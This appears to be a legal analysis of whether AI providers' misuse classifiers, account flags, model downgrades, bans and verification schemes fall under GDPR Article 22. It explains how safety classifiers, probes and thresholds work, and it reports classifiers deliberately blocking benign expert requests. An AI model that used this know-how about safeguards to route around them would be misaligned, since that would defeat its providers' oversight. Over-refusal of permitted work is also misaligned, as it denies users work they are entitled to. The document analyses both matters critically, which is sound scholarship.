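# Do AI Safety Classifiers Count as Automated Decisions under European Data Law?

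## The rule on automated decisions and five cases to test it on

AI providers, the companies that run AI models and decide who may use them, rely on automated safety classifiers to look for misuse. A classifier scores a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation for signs of prohibited use, and the provider's software can then act on the score by withholding the reply, moving the user to a weaker model or suspending the account. With three exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It is an open question whether this rule covers safety classifiers.

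As of December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on an AI provider's misuse classifier under Article 22. The nearest rulings concern other kinds of company. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's national data protection regulators, reported in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts without human involvement. It blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently for persistently low ratings. Uber has appealed. An AI provider that suspends suspicious accounts uses a similar process, but the drivers lost income, and a suspended chatbot user may not.

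A Belgian case is closer in subject because it was about breaches of content rules. Meta had removed some messages by the politician Tom Vandendriessche and shadow-banned other posts, which left them up but cut their reach. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, the court found no meaningful human intervention in either measure, but held that only the shadow ban affected him significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. More case law may follow. Westphal (2025) reported in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring* that an Austrian dispute over an online retailer's risk scoring was on its way to the EU's top court.

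Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its *Privacy Policy* that it does not take solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, found this statement in the version of 5 May 2026. *Public Data. Public Sources*, from the campaign site No AI Lockout, attributes to Anthropic's own transparency reporting a figure of 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Anthropic's statement could still be true if people take a real part in the bans, or if losing a Claude account is not a significant effect. These are different defences, and a regulator would want to know which one Anthropic means.

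### Whom the GDPR protects, and why chat logs count

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018, and it protects living people. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the large technology companies. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines a data subject as an identifiable living person and lists an online identifier among the things that can identify someone. A company cannot be a data subject, so a software firm that loses its business account has no Article 22 claim of its own, though an employee whose individual login the provider suspends might have one.

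The main duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. For users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, Anthropic names its Irish subsidiary as controller.

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft law to amend the GDPR, restates the test for "identifiable", which takes into account all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone. A question about solvents isn't about anyone on its own, but once it is linked to an account with a name, an email address and a payment card, it is a record of what a particular person asked and when. Anthropic lists prompts and outputs as personal data, along with IP addresses, device identifiers, log files and generated labels such as "USER12345".

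Replacing the name with a code does not change this while the provider can still link the code to its owner. Anthropic separates flagged content from the user's ID before training its classifiers on it, but reserves the power to re-identify it to enforce its usage rules. So the company can still find out who wrote the prompts most likely to lead to a restriction. A behavioural flag, which is a mark or score that a provider attaches to an account based on its activity over time, is personal data for the same reason.

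The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to narrow this definition, so that data would not always count as personal merely because someone could use it to identify an individual. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, October 2026) reports that member states have agreed to keep the existing definition. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

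### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

The idea behind the article goes back at least to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of human behaviour solely on automated processing, and a 1995 EU directive turned that into a general right (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The GDPR kept the right and added explicit references to profiling.

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives data subjects a right to be free from any decision that rests "solely on automated processing", which can include profiling, if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Article 4(4) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or behaviour, which is roughly what a misuse flag estimates.

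Paragraph 1 is worded as a "right", so lawyers long disagreed about whether a person had to invoke it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the point in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. It held that paragraph 1 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, regards the debate as closed. The lawyer Thomas Helbing gives a practical reason for this reading in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, which is that companies could otherwise count on people not knowing their rights. An AI provider therefore has to check its enforcement system against Article 22 in advance, rather than wait for a banned user to cite it.

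**Paragraph 2** lifts the prohibition in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Under the layered test Helbing describes, a controller needs both one of the ordinary legal grounds for processing in Article 6, such as a legitimate interest, and an exception under Article 22. A provider with an excellent reason to scan for bioweapons requests has met only the Article 6 requirement. The Commission wants to change the prohibition into a permission with conditions, which the digital rights network EDRi (2026) opposes, but the present text still applies.

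**Paragraph 3** requires a controller relying on the contract or consent exception to give the person at least human intervention, a chance to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. If the controller relies on an authorising law instead, that law must contain the safeguards, and the CJEU requires them to include the same three rights.

**Paragraph 4** restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data revealing a person's health, political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Even under an exception, a controller may base the decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent to their use or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. In both cases, the controller must also have suitable safeguards in place.

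Paragraph 4 could matter more to AI providers than to most companies, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and their politics. A classifier that detects signs of self-harm arguably processes health data by design. Helbing argues that the restriction covers the whole data set when sensitive and ordinary data can't be separated. A long conversation may well be such a data set.

Recital 71 helps explain these four paragraphs. A recital is an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which creates no rule by itself. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention as examples of decisions that the article should cover. It also states that a decision "may include a measure", that such measures should not concern a child, and that the safeguards should include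 an explanation of the decision reached, which paragraph 3 does not list.

The recital's examples of automated decisions that a law may authorise include those meant "to ensure the security and reliability of a service provided by the controller". An AI provider's misuse detection fits that description fairly well. But the recital only describes what legislators may permit, so the provider still needs a law that permits it.

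### Three conditions and what follows from them

The CJEU reads paragraph 1 as setting three cumulative conditions, so if one fails the article does not apply.

1. There must be a decision.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing.
3. It must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the courts and regulators read the word broadly. In SCHUFA, the CJEU accepted that a credit score can itself be a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which deal with online platforms, leave open the possibility that a recommender system's choice of content may also be a decision, notably where it has serious consequences for someone. Some automated outputs are probably too simple to count. Helbing reads the rule as requiring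 the machine to evaluate something about the person, which excludes a door lock that only matches a fingerprint.

Whether a decision is "solely" automated depends on whether a person really considers the outcome, and a reviewer who approves every score does not meet that test. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or contractual position, such as the termination of a contract. "Similarly significant" is the vaguest term and leaves AI providers and their users the most room for argument.

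Helbing lists another condition, that the person must be subject to the decision, meaning that they face a system whose rules someone else sets. Users of commercial AI models clearly do, so this condition makes little difference here.

If any condition is not met, the provider must meet only the GDPR's requirements for all processing, such as having a legal ground and giving people access to their data. If all three conditions are met and no exception applies, the provider may not make the decision by machine. If the contract or consent exception applies, the provider may do so, but must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision, as paragraph 3 requires. If a law authorises the decision, the provider must follow the safeguards in that law.

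When Article 22 applies, Articles 13 and 14 also require the controller to disclose, without being asked, that it makes such automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. The Dutch regulator fined Uber both for making unlawful decisions and for failing to provide the required information.

### The five cases

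Providers' restrictions run from a single withheld answer to the loss of an account. Five cases, A to E, cover that range. Each involves an individual in the EU and a restriction that takes effect before any employee looks at it.

**Case A: one blocked reply.** A user asks a chemistry question. The misuse classifier scores the exchange above a threshold, and the provider's software replaces the answer with a refusal. The user's account is unaffected, and they can rephrase and try again. It is doubtful whether the system has evaluated a person or only a piece of text. Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) draws a similar distinction: a fine for one speeding event involves no profiling, but monitoring someone's driving habits over time does. Article 22 does not require profiling, however, so the comparison weakens the user's claim but does not defeat it. The nearest precedent is the removal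 of single messages in the Belgian case.

**Case B: a weaker model.** After a classifier result, the provider's software moves the user to a less capable model at the same subscription price. The switch may last for one conversation or for weeks, and the user may not notice it. This looks more like Meta's shadow ban than a removed message because the service continues in a reduced form, but it isn't obvious that a politician's loss of audience and a subscriber's loss of access to a better model are equally serious.

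**Case C: a suspended account.** Over two months a user's account collects behavioural flags, none serious enough alone to justify a ban. Their total crosses a threshold, and the software suspends the account, which blocks access to the user's saved work. The user can appeal. This is Covington's repeat offender and is also close to the Uber case.

Such outcomes can be unstable, as in an American case described in Gadget Review's *A Judge Cut One Man Off From ChatGPT*. OpenAI's safety system flagged a man's account for weapons-related content in August 2025. OpenAI upheld the ban on appeal, then reversed it the next day and apologized. The ban may have been right, because a later lawsuit alleges that he went on to use ChatGPT to fabricate psychological reports about a woman, which he sent to her family and colleagues. Human reviewers can wrongly uphold a ban or wrongly lift one, and their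 decisions can affect people other than the user.

**Case D: cut off by an app developer.** A developer builds a tutoring app on a provider's model and sends a coded identifier for each end user along with that user's requests. The provider flags one identifier for misuse. The developer sees the flag but not the reasons for it, and closes that user's account in the app.

As in SCHUFA, one party makes the assessment, another acts on it, and a third bears the result. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* interprets the judgment as covering any service provider that supplies critical automated decision support to others, which would include the model provider here. Yet Anthropic's policy treats the business customer as the controller for apps built on Claude, and Anthropic as a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. That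 division is hard to reconcile with a provider that flags people under its own rules and for its own purposes. If the division did hold, the end user would have to seek an explanation from the business customer, which does not have one.

**Case E: refused access.** A freelance security researcher applies to a provider's verification scheme for a capability that ordinary accounts do not have, such as help with writing exploits for known software flaws. Software checks the applicant's identity documents, professional record and past use of the model, and rejects the application within a minute. The process is almost exactly that of the online credit application in recital 71. The effect is harder to classify, because the researcher loses nothing they already had. Helbing reports the prevailing view that refusing to enter into a contract has no legal effect in itself, though it may still significantly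 affect the person where the contract serves basic needs or they have no reasonable alternative. The researcher's case would then depend on whether other tools could do the same work.

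## How misuse classifiers and behavioural flags restrict access

In cases A to D, a classifier's score either triggers a restriction immediately or goes on the account's record, where it may count towards a later one. Article 22 concerns decisions about people, so it matters whether the software is assessing a piece of text or its author, and one classifier can do both.

### From a score to a blocked reply

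A misuse classifier is an AI model, usually much smaller than the model it guards. Its developers write rules about what to allow and block, which Anthropic calls the classifier's constitution. They then produce examples of allowed and prohibited conversations and train the classifier to tell them apart. The classifier gives each new conversation a score, which is roughly an estimate of how likely the content is to be harmful. The provider chooses a threshold, and its software blocks content that scores above it.

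A good classifier is expensive to run on every message, so providers put a cheap check in front of it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the system that Anthropic designed to guard its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has four steps:

1. While Claude writes a reply, a small formula called a linear probe computes a score from the model's internal activations, which are numbers that the model has to produce anyway. The probe therefore costs almost nothing.
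2. The software averages this score over recent words, so that one odd word does not set off an alarm.
3. If the average passes a first threshold, the software sends the exchange to a stronger classifier, which takes in the prompt together with the reply.
4. The software combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and stops the reply if the result passes a second threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues tried this on a month of live traffic from 1 December 2025, in a "shadow deployment", which normally means scoring messages without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or 500 requests in a million. An earlier version had refused 0.38%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds around 1% to the computing required, which explains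 how a company can screen everything.

Google and OpenAI use variations of the same idea. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's researchers give the probe two thresholds instead of one. The probe decides cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model that needs more compute handles the scores in between. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of its first check on biology requests, a fast classifier that determines only whether content is related to biology. A student's question about yeast would presumably go on to OpenAI's second check even if nothing about it looked suspicious.

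The main model can also refuse a request that no classifier has flagged, because providers train it to decline some requests. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes these refusals from classifier blocks and explains how developers can see which classifier stopped a request. An app's end users may see much the same message in both cases.

Some detection works by matching instead of scoring. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual abuse and exploitation that the company made to the US clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images not yet catalogued. Hash matching is close to the fingerprint lock that Helbing would leave outside Article 22, but his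 argument does not cover the classifier, because it has to estimate what an image shows.

### Why providers block harmless requests on purpose

Lowering a threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more innocent requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it was the most capable model the company had released to the general public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests it knew were probably benign. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards as a whole triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That is far higher than 0.05%, but the two figures are hard to compare because a session can contain many requests and the safeguards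 cover different subjects.

A classifier can work as Anthropic intended and still block someone who has done nothing wrong, such as a programmer whose routine request falls inside the safety margin. This can also happen with requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, meaning useful for both good and harm. In biology these include virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic means to block them on Fable 5 whoever asks. If a vaccine researcher sends one, the classifier has identified the subject correctly, so the company would not count the block as a false positive, though the researcher might. Published false positive rates can therefore be low while many innocent people lose access to something they need.

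Experts are more likely than other people to have harmless questions flagged. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first-generation system wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test but 26% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Larger classifiers generally did better, which suggests that the smaller ones lacked the chemistry knowledge to distinguish difficult questions from dangerous ones.

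Two updates to Fable 5 show that retraining can raise or lower a classifier's error rate. In June 2026 Anthropic retrained the cyber classifier to close a gap that Amazon researchers had found, and acknowledged that the new version flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 had also launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In August Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to define exemptions for benign uses in more detail, then retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Developers can therefore make a classifier safer without making it stricter, but this improvement took weeks of work, and users were subject to the broader classifier in the meantime.

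Anthropic chose a wider cyber safety margin for the later Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, although the company also reduced false positives compared with Fable 5's launch. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had recently paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". On that account, adequate classifiers have become a condition for selling the model at all. A user contesting a restriction would also be interested to know that the company had measured its own classifiers against an internal standard and found that they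 fell short.

### From judging a message to judging a person

A provider can block a reply without assessing the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model takes in, including files, web search results and saved memory. A user who asks for a summary of a web page about malware may therefore trigger a restriction because of text someone else wrote. That is reasonable if the purpose is to stop one harmful output, but the restriction is poor evidence about the user.

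However, the distinction between scoring a text and evaluating a person is becoming less clear. To block fewer legitimate requests, Anthropic is also "factoring in a range of account trust signals", which it does not list. If two people send the same prompt and one is refused because of their account's age or history, the provider has evaluated something about that person, even though it blocked only one reply. In such a system, Case A would look much more like profiling than it does when the score depends on the text alone.

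Other software assesses accounts directly by reviewing their history. Fable 5's safeguards include retrospective analysis of misuse patterns. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the Claude features that fall under the EU's platform law, adds user reports as a second source of cases. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the usage rules, breach of the terms of service, and opening an account from an unsupported location.

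Providers say little about how they use an account's history to decide on a ban. A simple system would add a point for each flagged exchange, or more if the subject was especially serious, let old points expire, and ban the account automatically when the total reached a set level. Case C assumes a system like this. The same total, calculated from the same data, could instead put the account in a queue for an employee to review.

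Age prediction goes furthest in this direction because it can restrict users who have sent no prohibited message. OpenAI began introducing it in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the user's stated age, the account's age, the times of day it is active and how its use changes over time. If the system estimates that the user is probably a minor, ChatGPT restricts some kinds of content. Adults wrongly classified as minors can prove their age. Age prediction evaluates a personal characteristic from behaviour, so it fits the GDPR's definition of profiling more closely than a chemistry filter does. Recital 71 says such measures should not concern children, but age prediction deliberately singles them out in order to protect them.

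When an app is built on a provider's model, as in case D, the provider sees requests arriving from the developer's account and can't tell one end user from another. If one person misuses the app, the provider's obvious remedy is to cut off everyone. OpenAI uses safety identifiers to avoid this. The developer turns each user's name or email address into a code by hashing it, and attaches the code to that user's requests. Hashing is a one-way calculation that always gives the same code for the same input. OpenAI can then add up classifier results for each code and limit or block one code while the rest of the app keeps working.

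The design protects privacy in one respect, because the provider doesn't need to learn anyone's name. But the code is only useful if it stays the same over time, and the developer can always work out whose it is. A flag against the code therefore follows a particular person, at least within that app. If the developer closes the account because of the flag, the flag itself may count as the decision, depending on how heavily the developer relied on it.

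### Weaker models, bans and appeals

When a classifier fires, the mildest response is a refusal. The next mildest is what Anthropic calls a fallback, in which the software reruns the blocked request on a less capable model in the same conversation. On Opus 5.5, questions about virology can trigger a fallback to Opus 5, and attempts to write software exploits can trigger one to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic shows a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. They can do this at any time, but the same safeguards may fire again. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked without a fallback.

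This makes the mildest version of case B a fairly minor restriction, because the user knows what happened and can edit the request or move back. But Anthropic chose to give that notice, and it did not always do so. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against work on developing other frontier language models, and Anthropic made them visible only after complaints. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Hidden degradation would be much harder to defend, because users who aren't told their answers are weaker don't know there is anything to object to or appeal.

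How much worse the weaker model performs depends on the task. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. These were different tasks, possibly harder ones, so the gap is only a rough guide to what a diverted user loses. On Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic also charges for some requests that its biology, model-development and reasoning-extraction classifiers stop before the model produces any output. The company says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these classifiers have its lowest false positive rates.

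Account bans are the most severe of the common restrictions, and their number has risen steeply. The table compares Anthropic's figures for two half-years and includes percentages calculated from them. The 2025 column comes from an earlier edition of the same report.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
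| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, to about 63,000 a day. If an employee spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 650 eight-hour shifts a day. This makes it hard to believe that someone carefully reviews every ban individually before it takes effect, which matters for Anthropic's statement that it takes no solely automated decisions with significant effects. The figures do not prove that software acts alone, since an employee might approve bans in batches or look only at some kinds of case.

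More than one in ten appeals now succeeds, up from one in thirty, which could mean that Anthropic is making more mistakes or that it has become more willing to correct them. The 0.37% figure can't be read as an error rate for bans, because only about 3.5% of banned accounts appealed. Those who didn't may include both spammers who opened another account and innocent people who gave up. The total of 11.4 million also includes people who signed up from unsupported countries, whom a misuse classifier may never have scored, and Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason.

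Anthropic says that consumers it bans for breaking its usage rules can still log in to export their data or delete their account. To appeal, a banned user logs in and fills out a form, and Anthropic's Safeguards team can then investigate. If the provider in case C had this policy, the user would lose the service but could recover their saved work, which would make the ban less severe.

### Verified access for cyber and biology work

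A provider that blocks dual-use requests from everyone needs a way to give legitimate users access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to all, while organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. *Frontier Labs Are Making Access Policy Part of the Model*, a post on the Tech Jack Solutions trade blog, reports that OpenAI similarly limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to authenticated defenders.

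Under these verification programmes, the provider must assess whether the applicant can be trusted with dangerous requests, whereas a classifier assesses whether a request is dangerous. Many applicants will be companies or universities, which have no rights under Article 22. For Opus 5, Anthropic invites life-sciences organisations to apply for the biology programme, but describes the cyber programme as being for users with a legitimate defensive purpose. That description could include the freelance researcher in case E.

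On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Every European subscriber lost access without being individually assessed. With a working nationality check, Anthropic could have kept its American users and refused the others individually. That would have been less disruptive overall, but it would have looked far more like the decisions that Article 22 covers.

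### Why most flagged users can be innocent

If misuse is rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags. For example, a hypothetical provider has 10 million users, and 1,000 of them misuse the model. A classifier that catches 95% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users would flag 950 misusers and about 10,000 others.

- Correct flags: 95% of 1,000 is 950.
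- Wrong flags: 0.1% of 9,999,000 is 9,999.
- Share of flagged users who are misusers: 950 out of 10,949, or about 8.7%.

More than nine in ten of the flagged users have done nothing wrong. This happens even though the classifier is working properly, because innocent users so outnumber misusers that a tiny error rate among them produces more flags than a high detection rate among misusers. If the provider suspended everyone with a flag, it would suspend about ten innocent people for each misuser. That ratio may be tolerable for blocking a reply, but it is much harder to accept for a ban.

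A second check helps a great deal. If it confirms 90% of the correct flags and only 5% of the wrong ones, 855 misusers and about 500 innocent users remain flagged, so 63% of those still flagged are misusers. However, the provider now misses 145 misusers instead of 50. More than a third of the people it restricts are still innocent, so what the provider does to people after the checks matters more than the number of checks.

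The improvement also depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If the same technical vocabulary causes false flags in both, the second will repeat most of the first one's errors, and the share of misusers will stay close to 8.7%. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, which is one reason to combine them. A human reviewer could be even more independent, if they examine the conversation rather than defer to the score.

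Waiting for several flags before acting is another kind of second check, and it has the same weakness. If errors fell at random and each message from an innocent user had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, a user who sent 2,000 messages would have a 63% chance of at least one flag but only an 8% chance of three or more. In practice, errors do not fall at random. A chemist whose daily questions resembled the expert-level ones in the 2025 test would have received two or three flags for every ten questions from that older classifier. A rule that suspends accounts after three flags would spare most ordinary users but could suspend the chemist within a morning.

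## When a score or flag is itself a decision

The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that its credit scores fell outside Article 22 because they only informed decisions that others took, and it lost. An AI provider might make the same argument about its misuse flags. Whether it still can depends on how far the ruling applies beyond credit.

### The refused loan and SCHUFA's defence

SCHUFA sells lenders predictions about whether people will repay their debts. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong.

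SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method in general terms. Nathan Genicot gives the score as 85.96% in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). SCHUFA refused to disclose the factors behind the score or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions about contracts.

The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be a decision.

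The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that the result of a creditworthiness calculation could be a "decision" under Article 22. The judges read the term broadly, citing recital 71 and the fact that the article covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects.

The calculation was also solely automated, because SCHUFA's scoring was profiling by software. Since a score affects someone only when it is used, the CJEU assessed the effect on OQ by looking at what banks did with the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a "determining role" in the granting of credit, and the CJEU held that producing it was itself a decision with at least a significant effect.

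The CJEU treated SCHUFA's calculation as the automated step and the bank's refusal as its effect. Noguera (2024) writes in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that a bank employee made the final decision, and that companies had previously assumed such a step kept them outside Article 22. An employee's involvement may still prevent the bank's own refusal from being solely automated, but if the employee nearly always follows the score, the score itself still counts as a decision.

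The CJEU also relied on the purpose of Article 22. If scoring counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, companies could avoid the prohibition by dividing the work between them. The company producing the score would escape Article 22's conditions, and the person would have nobody to ask for an explanation. Since Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful in these circumstances unless an exception applied. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to check whether a German law on scoring provided one.

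The formal ruling is narrower than this reasoning. It concerns a credit agency's automated estimate of someone's ability to pay, when a third party draws strongly on that estimate "to establish, implement or terminate a contractual relationship". Applying the ruling to classifiers that detect AI misuse therefore relies on analogy.

### The argument that a misuse flag is a decision

The analogy needs five premises:

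1. The flag evaluates something about an identifiable person, and not only a text.
2. Software produces the flag without human involvement.
3. Whoever restricts the user draws strongly on the flag.
4. The restriction has a legal or similarly significant effect on the user.
5. The SCHUFA ruling extends from credit scores to misuse flags, including flags that one company both produces and acts on.

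If all five premises are true, the flag is an Article 22 decision, and the company that produced it needs an exception. Premise 2 is true of nearly every classifier result. Whether premise 4 is true depends on the restriction, which can range from a blocked reply to a permanent ban. The other three can be disputed in almost every case.

The argument that a score or flag is itself a decision matters when the restriction depends on a further step, such as approval by an employee or action by another company. Users do not need the argument when the provider's software imposes the restriction itself, because the restriction is then already an automated decision, as it was when Uber's software deactivated drivers.

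### Does a classifier evaluate a person or a text?

SCHUFA's scores were about people, whereas a basic prompt classifier would give the same text the same score whoever wrote it. A provider can therefore argue that the classifier's score doesn't evaluate any personal aspect of the writer. Recital 71 describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects", and the CJEU referred to this evaluation when it explained the risks that Article 22 addresses.

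The provider has the better argument as long as the score depends only on the text and affects nothing beyond the reply. A question about nerve agents reveals little about its author, who may be a student, a novelist or a toxicologist. A user could still argue that Article 22 does not require profiling, and that writing a prompt is in any case behaviour, which the recital lists as a personal aspect.

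When a provider stores a classifier score on a user's account, it is using the score to predict what the user will do next, on the assumption that people with such a record are more likely to misuse the model. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, reasoned about borrowers in much the same way. The same score can therefore concern a text when the software blocks a reply, and a person a month later when it counts towards a suspension. Anthropic uses account trust signals, so some of this evaluation of the user already happens at the first block.

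### Does the ruling cover flags used inside one company?

The CJEU's answer refers to a third party that receives the score, and the gap the court wanted to close arose because the scorer and the lender were different companies. A provider that acts on its own flags could argue that no such gap exists, because it can explain how its classifier works.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), nevertheless applied the SCHUFA ruling to a single organisation two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. The case concerned AMAS, an algorithm developed by the public employment service to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. AMAS used data such as age, sex, education, health, care duties and previous employment to sort people into groups with high, medium or low chances. Advisers then discussed the result with the jobseeker and decided the final grouping. The data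 protection authority had banned the system in 2020, but a lower court had lifted the ban because the advisers made the final decision.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment. It held that the score would itself be an automated decision if it decisively determined a jobseeker's group and so had a legal or similarly significant effect. The advisers' final say did not rule this out, since the lender in SCHUFA also had the final say. The service's training of advisers to question the score did not rule it out either, because a score can be decisive without being the only factor.

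However, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not find that AMAS was an Article 22 decision. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered or how much those factors counted.

The lower court, the Federal Administrative Court, then ruled on 1 September 2025 that AMAS did not breach Article 22. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that advisers interviewed each jobseeker before making an assessment, had authority to correct the score, and could ask for a plausibility check. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and the service monitored whether advisers routinely accepted scores. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations, but the court saw no sign that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive.

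The court did not allow a further ordinary appeal, though the authority could still bring an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The employment service had planned to make AMAS compulsory but never did, so the court relied heavily on instructions and safeguards. An AI provider whose staff had already handled thousands of flags could expect questions about what those staff did in practice.

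These rulings do not bind courts outside Austria. But if other courts rejected them, Article 22 would cover credit scores that a bank bought but not scores from an identical system that the bank built itself, with a clerk approving the results. That would be odd, because the number of companies involved makes little difference to the applicant. Premise 5 is therefore probably true, although the CJEU has yet to confirm it.

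### How much reliance is strong?

The CJEU set no percentage. Its only indication of scale, "in almost all cases", was the Wiesbaden court's finding about how banks used one agency's scores. The law firm Bristows reads the ruling as excluding a score when the company that receives it relies heavily on other factors. In *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, Bristows also hoped that regulators would explain what "draws strongly" means in practice.

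The German text helps somewhat because German was the language of the case. It uses *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisive", for both "strongly" and "determining" in the English version. A reviewer who takes a flag seriously but often overrides it arguably draws strongly on it in the ordinary English sense, even though the flag is not decisive.

The finding about banks concerned how often people with poor scores were refused loans, so the equivalent figure for misuse flags is the share of flagged users whom the provider goes on to restrict. The Wiesbaden court did not need to find that most refusals were due to poor scores, or that a good score guaranteed a loan.

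Suppose a provider's software flags 1,000 accounts and its employees suspend 970 of them. The flag looks decisive, even if the provider suspends many other accounts because of user reports. If the employees read the conversations and suspended only 300, the flag would look more like a prompt to investigate. No court or regulator appears to have said where the line falls between these figures.

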